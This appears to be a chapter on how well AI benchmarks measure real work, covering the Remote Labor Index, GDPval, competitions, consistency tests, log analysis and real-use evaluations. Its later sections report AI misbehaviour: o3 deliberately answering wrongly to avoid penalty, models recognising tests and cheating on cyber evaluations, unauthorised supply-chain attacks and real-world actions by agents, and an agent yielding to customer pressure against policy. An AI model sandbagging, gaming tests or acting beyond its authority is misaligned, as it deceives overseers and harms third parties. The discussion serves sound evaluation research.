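The Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from finished jobs:

1. They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 a project. A smaller number of projects came from other sources.
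2. They removed private details, checked that each brief contained everything a freelancer would need, and kept 240 projects.
3. The agent receives the brief, the client's files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. Its instructions tell it not to ask any questions.
4. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's. They decide whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's version does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The majority view counts.

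The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in 2025, Manus, passed 6 of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 to the freelancers, about 1.2% of the set's total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grading was reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success, and in a random sample of 50 projects they found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

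### What the two sets of rules exclude

| Kind of work | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Excluded | Excluded |
| Contact with clients or colleagues | Excluded | Excluded |
| Private information | Tasks that need personal data excluded | Most legal work excluded, personal details removed elsewhere |
| Software and files | Tasks that need proprietary software excluded | Anything that judges can't view in a web browser excluded |
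| Results that take time to appear, such as search rankings | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Long-term, open-ended roles | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Commercial and business writing | Included | Excluded |

Most of these exclusions probably make the scores too high as a guide to whole jobs, but the last one makes the score lower. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, so they would have added little information. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to track progress, but if writing had made up a tenth of the projects and the best agent had passed half of those, its score would have been about 7% instead of 2.5%.

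Coverage is much lower when work is divided more finely. GDPval's 220 public tasks involve 63% of the "work activities" in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. (The 1,470 are presumably the tasks of the 44 occupations, since the full database has 18,797.) The Index includes projects from 9 of Upwork's 12 main categories but only 23 of its 64 subcategories, or 36%. A category counts as covered if it has even one example, so these figures don't measure the share of real work that the benchmarks cover.

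Even combined, benchmarks leave most job tasks uncovered. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* combines 29 of them and finds that they cover 924 of the 18,797 O\*NET tasks, about 5%. Mercor sells expert help with AI training and evaluation, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps.

### Why the results were so far apart

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Index. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests.

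Both benchmarks require work at least as good as a professional's, so the Index's pass mark was not much harder to reach. GDPval also counts some usable work as a failure. When other experts re-examined a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its deliverables bad or catastrophic. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

The main difference was the type of work. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Index includes a lot of video, 3D models, graphic design, games and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and charts that an agent could produce by writing code.

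Visual work is not always harder for AI models than text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on PowerPoint files. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

Grading noise probably narrowed the gap between models and experts on GDPval. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, and inconsistent judgments pull scores towards the middle. Task length is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two benchmarks' results than it first appears. The typical Index project took a person 11.5 hours, against 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But in later Index results, agents were at least as likely to pass projects that had taken people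 longer.

### One project: a flat and its bathroom

One client wanted designs for a flat. The inputs were a scanned property plan in metric units, photographs and some extra measurements. The brief asked for:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a board of materials and a 3D model
- six furniture layouts, with measurements in feet and inches
- lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet-installation plans for the chosen layout
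- a clean digital version of the original plan.

That makes more than 30 files, and they have to be consistent with one another. An agent that got each of 31 files right 95% of the time, independently, would get the whole set right only about 20% of the time. A client might accept a small flaw, but not drawings that show the bathroom door in different places.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, compares three newer AI models on this project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of the bathroom with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures that a builder or designer could not have used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan and built the best 3D model of the three, but a client would still not have accepted the work.

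Inconsistency of this kind was common in the original tests too. Evaluators found it in 14.8% of deliverables. In one, a house changed appearance from one view to the next. They judged 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes.

The false picture also shows why the Index still needs human judges. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which AI agents are still poor at. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a buyer relying on its scores would have badly overestimated what they could do.

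### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Results published | Best model | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In June 2026, Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag said she did not expect agents to improve quickly (商傳媒, *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成*, 2026), but the best score nearly quadrupled within a month.

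Part of the July jump came from better test conditions. In 2025, agents spent an average of $2.34 on a project, and many were limited to one hour. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Nobody has published a test of the older models under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the conditions. The new conditions are arguably fairer, because a business with a $600 job would happily spend $50 on an agent.

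The latest results are harder to attribute to the test setup. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's newest model, and the comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 41.3% for that model at high effort and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project. With 240 projects, the 41.3% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, far too small to account for the lead. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, since all but ten of the projects are private.

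Agents have become much better at producing complete, usable work of the kinds in the Index, including some they almost always failed at a year ago, but they still fail on more than half of the projects.

In updated GDPval results, the best model wins or ties roughly 74% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester that runs an adapted version, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On its scale, that gap means judges would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

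### What a perfect score would leave unknown

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that passed every project in the Index might still be worse than people at the work the Index excludes. Passing would show that the agent can carry out a complete brief, but freelancers often have to help write the brief, by asking what the client wants and explaining what is possible, and then revise the work when the client changes their mind.

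Patwardhan and colleagues tested one part of this by shortening GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find the data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It couldn't ask anyone for that context, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would ask good questions if allowed to.

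A score also leaves out the time people need to check the work. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the professional would need to do the task alone. On GDPval, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 0.39, so the expected time per task is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professionals, but using it would have made them only 1.12 times as fast.

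With a perfect model, w would be 1 and the task would take about 114 minutes, which is 3.6 times as fast as working alone. To save more time, the professional would have to check less, which is safe only if they have good reason to trust the model. The calculation somewhat understates the time AI saves because it ignores the time managers spend reviewing human work.

It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is roughly 2 in every 100 tasks. Like the coding tests, both benchmarks count such a mistake as an ordinary failure, though one could cost an employer more than the model saves on the other 98 tasks.

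Even if AI could reliably do every task in a job, that would not determine what happens to the job. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want to deal with a person, and institutions may need someone to hold accountable. Lower costs can also increase demand enough for employment in an industry to grow.

### Hiring and earnings on Upwork

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT appeared, demand for freelancers fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, ratings and job history became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients now seem to be treating freelancers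 in these fields as more interchangeable.

Small jobs have suffered most, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The median Index project cost $200, so many of its projects fall in that range. But agents could complete fewer than 5% of Index projects at the time.

The Index's exclusions may explain part of this mismatch. Writing jobs on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, more than jobs in translation or IT. The Index leaves out most kinds of writing, so its 2.5% automation rate is a poor measure of the threat to freelance writers. Clients may also have accepted work below a professional's standard because it was nearly free, which an automation rate can't measure. Other causes are possible, since jobs fell in 11 of the 12 categories the article covers.

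In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, job postings that involve AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than similar postings. People hired by the hour worked about 41% longer on them, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) stresses that these are associations, not effects of AI. The figures suggest that the projects are bigger rather than better paid by the hour.

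These studies group jobs by their exposure to AI or by whether a posting involves it, not by how well agents perform them, so they can't establish whether benchmark scores predict hiring. The Index could help because its projects use Upwork's own categories. Researchers could check whether demand falls first in the categories where agents start to succeed, but the Index averages about ten projects per category, so they would need a larger benchmark to be confident of the answer.

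## Evaluation designs that keep the hard cases in

Some studies of medicine, coding and freelance work included cases that test rules leave out, using intention-to-screen analysis, randomised trials and tasks taken from finished jobs. Trials and real jobs are expensive to organise, but evaluators have other designs, most of them cheaper, and each addresses a different weakness of ordinary benchmarks.

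### Reporting what the test left out

The simplest option is to leave the test unchanged and publish its exclusions with the score. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, did this in December 2026 for Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had been through a security review and that nobody had planted a way in, so a model had to find its own.

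OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Three conditions came with these results:

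| Condition | Effect on the result as a guide to real attacks |
|---|---|
| No security team watching | Too high for a company that would notice an intruder and respond |
| The model's cyber safeguards switched off | Too high for users of the public version, but suitable for judging what someone could do after getting round the safeguards |
| A setup error that gave the model a head start | Too high, by an unknown amount |

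All three made the task easier, so a failure is more informative than a success. If GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break in with nobody watching, it would be very unlikely to break into a defended copy of the same network. GPT-6.2 Astra's success doesn't show that it could break into the defended copy. Success is more informative when a condition makes the test harder, as a tight budget does, because a model that succeeds would probably also succeed with a larger budget, and one that fails might too.

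The use of only one network limits this result more than the small number of runs does. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which a model with a 78% success rate would do only about 5% of the time, so its rate on this network is probably above 78%. More runs on the same network would not show how the model does on another.

Reporting exclusions takes almost no effort. The main objection is that it tells readers the direction of an error but not its size. The AI Security Institute had already said that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, but a reader can't work out from this how often the same attack would succeed against a company that has them. Readers may also never see the test conditions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, mentions the disabled safeguards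 in the summary but not in the headline, which gives the time of the quickest run.

Most evaluators report much less than AISI did. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some settings may be missing only from the databases, since somebody has to copy each one from the original report. The differences in scores are harder to explain that way, and readers can't tell what caused them without the settings.

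### Hidden tests and tests from the future

Contamination is impossible if the test doesn't exist when the developer finishes the system. In the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that repair software, entrants submitted their systems first, and the organisers then tested them on bug reports written after the deadline. A hidden test is a weaker safeguard because the questions already exist, although the organisers keep them private.

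Building a test from recent material can change a score considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws in training, but the newer flaws could also be harder. Running both versions on a model trained before either set of flaws was published would help to separate these explanations, because that model could not have seen discussions of either set. Either way, the rebuilt test is more useful for comparing new models, since none can score higher than 100% on the original.

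Organisers have to keep replacing future tests, because later models can train on the questions once they are published. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last. Hidden questions last longer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, and it estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Testing a company's model over the internet also sends the hidden questions to that company's computers.

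The more basic objection is that keeping a test secret doesn't restore the kinds of cases its organisers excluded. *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging*, a study of 118 contests held between 2017 and 2022, found that the organisers determine how diverse the data are and so how widely the resulting models can be applied.

### Whether competitions find the best system

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give competition results much more weight. They say that older evaluation methods don't suit systems that can receive almost any input and produce almost any output, and that leaked test data is the hardest problem to solve. Competition organisers have years of practice at preventing leaks because some entrants try to cheat. Most of the team worked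 at Kaggle, Google's competition platform, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their argument about leaks is sound.

In an older, opposing argument, *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) points out that a contest with a hidden test can still reward luck. If someone flips a fair coin ten times, the chance of eight or more heads is about 5%. If 100 people each flip ten times, somebody will almost certainly get at least eight heads without breaking the rules. In the same way, even if each team is limited to one or two entries, the best of several hundred entries may still be a lucky one.

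Oakden-Rayner applied this to a contest to find collapsed lungs on X-rays, which attracted 351 teams. The top two scores differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oakden-Rayner calculated that showing such a difference was real would take 920,000 cases, even with only two entrants. The whole dataset had about 3,200. After an adjustment for the number of entries, the winner was reliably better only than teams ranked about 192nd or lower. In a pneumonia contest with 3,000 test images, the equivalent cutoff was 30th place.

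He admits that the statistics are rough. They also probably overstate the number of cases needed, because every team's system was tested on the same X-rays, and comparing two systems case by case can detect smaller differences than comparing their totals. But the conclusion about close finishes still holds, since a lead of 0.0014 is tiny by any method.

Luck has a much smaller effect on the winner's score than on who wins. Suppose 100 entries would each get 80% of all possible cases right, and the hidden test has 1,000 cases. Chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 100 independent results is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner would score about 83%. With 10,000 cases, it would score about 81%. A buyer would be wrong to think the winner was the best of the 100, but its score would be fairly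 close to its true accuracy on that kind of case.

The two sides are therefore mostly arguing about different things. A well-run competition provides good evidence that scores don't come from memorised answers, but it doesn't reliably show that the first-placed system is better than the tenth. Organisers could make the ranking more reliable by running the leading entries on a second hidden test, since an entry that placed high by luck would need the same luck again to stay there.

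Oakden-Rayner also argues that competitions don't produce models that hospitals can use, and concludes that they mainly serve to attract publicity and talent. DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard* disputes this for competitions in general. DrivenData has run competitions for more than a decade and says that winning solutions often go straight into working systems, though sometimes nothing further happens. The company is promoting its own business, but a model that won by luck can still be useful to a client if it is good enough for the job, even if it wasn't the best entry.

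### Hard cases on purpose, repeated

Most benchmarks give credit for a single correct answer, but many uses require a system to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people can answer and AI models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

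The Google team built the test in stages:

1. They wrote 321 questions. Each had to make at least one of five AI models fail at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote four close variants of each question, for example by changing the names or the layout of a picture, and kept a variant only if it also caused a failure. They managed this for 315 questions.
3. Four people answered each original question without a calculator or internet access. The team dropped the 64 questions that fewer than three of them got right.
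4. They audited the rest, removed 115 more for ambiguity and other faults, and kept three variants of each. That left 136 families of four questions.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. The team then measured how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged about 86%.

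If tries were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would be right on all 16 with a probability of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The measured figures were much higher:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16, if tries were independent | Right on all 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
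| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The measured figures are higher because failures aren't independent. A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so its failures fall on fewer families. If GPT-6.2 Astra always failed on 12 of the 544 questions (2.2%) and never on the others, and those 12 were all in different families, it would fail 12 of the 136 families and pass about 91%, close to the measured 92.4%.

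For most models, consistent and intermittent failures both matter. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If a model gets a question right on five of the six runs, its single-try score on that question is 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs from the six avoid the wrong answer, so its score for four tries in a row is 33%. Across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions they got wrong on all six runs and half from questions they got right only some of the time.

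Random and persistent failures need different remedies. If a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time at random, a user can ask three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate to about 0.7%. Repeating the question doesn't help if the model always gets it wrong, but that kind of failure is easier to find before release because one try is enough to reveal it.

Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%). A test designer who judged difficulty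 by what people find hard would therefore tend to leave out the cases that are hardest for models.

The main objection is that the questions were selected to make models fail, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use. If questions like these made up 2% of what users ask, a model that was consistently right on 86% of them and 99.9% of everything else would be consistently right on about 99.6% overall. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the selection, but note that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen to defeat those models.

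The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. On the original questions kept in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. The study did not have the same people answer repeatedly or try the variants, so it does not show that people are more consistent than models.

Short questions are practical to repeat. Six runs of 544 questions produce 3,264 answers per model. Writing the questions took more work, including collecting 1,260 answers from people, and fewer than half of the complete families passed the checks. Repeating a task that takes an agent several hours would require far more resources, although consistency matters at least as much for such tasks.

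### Checking whether scores predict anything

Researchers can also test a benchmark's predictive validity by calculating how closely the scores of many systems agree with a later outcome. A common measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the benchmark and the outcome put the systems in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Gevers and Daelemans did this for four well-known common-sense benchmarks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026). The benchmarks test, for instance, whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene or tell what an ambiguous word refers to. The researchers ran 23 models on them and on eight other tasks that should need the same ability, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or recognising an indirect request.

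The benchmarks were useful for only a few of the eight tasks. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the task about false beliefs, and the benchmarks were also good predictors of rank on a task about physical events. But for five of the eight tasks they had no consistent positive correlation, and for two of those five some correlations were negative. On average, a model's place on a benchmark differed from its place on a task by six, compared with 7.7 if the 23 models were shuffled at random. Choosing a model by its benchmark rank for an arbitrary one of these tasks would therefore have been little better than guessing.

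Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether the benchmarks added anything to simpler information such as model size. Large models tend to do well on everything, so a benchmark may predict an outcome only because it reflects size. After the researchers controlled for size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant, though 23 models are too few for a sensitive test. The benchmarks did better in a second check, which predicted results for each model family using data from the other five. Size and unrelated benchmarks explained almost none of the variation on the false-belief and physical-event tasks, but adding the common-sense scores raised the share explained to nearly half for each.

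The researchers also tested versions of the benchmarks that other teams had revised by filtering out bad questions or changing the wording, but these didn't help. Most ranked the models much as the originals did. The reworded version of WinoGrande ranked them differently, but its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35. Removing faulty questions is still worthwhile because it makes a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily make the score a better guide to anything else.

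Some of the weak correlations may be due to noise. One of the eight tasks had only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough on its own to change the models' ranking. The study also tested only openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. And because the eight tasks are themselves small test sets, the study shows how well one kind of test predicts another, but not how well a test predicts a system's performance at work.

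Checking whether benchmark scores predict real-world outcomes is slow. Researchers would need outcomes from many systems in real use, and developers would have replaced most of those systems by the time the data arrived. A correlation can also weaken if developers start training models specifically to raise the score, because the score may then go up without any change in the outcome it used to predict.

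### Reading what the agent did

An agent can take thousands of steps before it submits an answer, and most benchmarks record only whether the answer passed. Log analysis means examining those steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* applies it to τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer-service worker. The agent talks to a customer played by another AI model, looks up bookings in a database and must follow the airline's written policy.

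The researchers had logs from 13 agents on 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which more capable agents did worse than weaker ones, since either pattern suggests a fault in the task. They used these patterns to write instructions for two AI models, which read the logs and judged whether each answer should have passed. The researchers checked the results by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

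The agents succeeded on all five repeated tries for an average of 20.8% of tasks on the full benchmark, and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. This implies that they consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so half the benchmark had been measuring almost nothing. Removing tasks partly because agents fail them is bound to raise the average, so it matters that the tasks were also checked by hand. Another team independently found many of the same faults.

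The logs also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Real customers would soon discover this and more of them would ask for exceptions, much as players of Dota 2 and Go learned to repeat whatever beat the program.

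Scores can also be too high for reasons that can be found only by reading the logs. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks, presumably because the right response to many requests was to refuse them. If those were the same tasks as in τ-Bench Airline, that agent would have scored above the average of the 13 agents on the five-try measure.

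Small budgets have the opposite effect. An agent that runs out of time or computing gets the same mark as one that finishes with a wrong answer, but its log stops in the middle of promising work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites research on cyberattack tasks in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text an agent could process, so each tenfold increase in the budget brought a similar gain. A score from such a test applies only to the budget used. AISI has also found that raising the usual limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. A limit that was generous for last year's agents may cut off this year's, which can make good use of much more time, and so make progress look slower than it is.

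How an agent gets its results matters because a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do next time. An agent that found the answer online will fail when the answer isn't there. Some people object that only results matter, which is reasonable for a finished piece of work but not for a test. A more practical objection is that people can't read millions of words of logs, so evaluators have to use AI models to read them, and those make mistakes too. The researchers reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and recommend checking a sample of the AI reader's labels against human ones. For rare and serious events, such as deleting a database, people can check every case that the AI reader flags, but this won't catch the cases it misses.

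### Tests that a model can recognise

Logs sometimes show a model thinking about the test itself. In one log that the same researchers cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". An agent may also be able to work out who is testing it. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). AISI had tried to hide its identity, but the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

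This is a particular problem for safety tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. Let r be the chance that a model recognises a test, h_test its rate of harmful actions when it does, and h_real its rate when it believes the situation is real. The test then measures:

measured rate = r × h_test + (1 − r) × h_real

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and acts harmfully in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. The measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. In real use, where the model has no test to recognise, the rate would be 10%, more than three times as high. If evaluators made the tests realistic enough that the same model recognised only 20% of them, its measured rate would rise to 8.2%.

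Simulated tests could also overstate the danger, because a model that detects a simulation may treat its actions there as harmless. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. If the model treated the simulation as a game, that result might exaggerate the danger. But it would be unwise to assume so, because AISI has also reported a case outside a simulation. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

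### Building tests from real use

Building tests from what people actually do can make them harder to recognise. Researchers based RealityTest, a benchmark that AISI released in June 2026, on the ways real users ask whether they are talking to an AI. It covers five languages, in text and speech. Such material probably contains the misspellings, odd phrasing and missing context that test writers tend to remove, which makes it more representative and less obviously artificial.

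The best figures on how simulated users affect results come from another τ-Bench test, in which the agent works for a shop. Caban describes a study that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions, which could help a model detect that it is being tested.

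Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were also less accurate for AAVE speakers. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could release it without knowing that it served some real customers worse.

Using real material also creates problems. People's conversations and files are private, so evaluators need permission to use them or have to remove personal details, which can also remove the context that made a case difficult. Real requests don't come with an answer key, so somebody has to judge the replies. What people ask for also depends on what they think a system can do. Someone who gave up asking a chatbot to read floor plans two years ago, for example, has left no recent request of that kind for a test to include.

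The main objection to using recorded conversations is that they can't respond to a new model. If the new model asks a question the old one didn't, the transcript contains no answer, and the evaluator has to stop there or have a simulated user continue. Recorded requests are therefore better for testing a single reply than a long exchange.

Testing the system in supervised use avoids this problem. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British government bodies DSIT and NCSC, describes testing leading models in the government's own cyber defence, because evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of how they perform. The people using the system can answer its questions, and its mistakes have real consequences. This makes the evidence more relevant, but it also means the system must be reasonably safe before the test begins.
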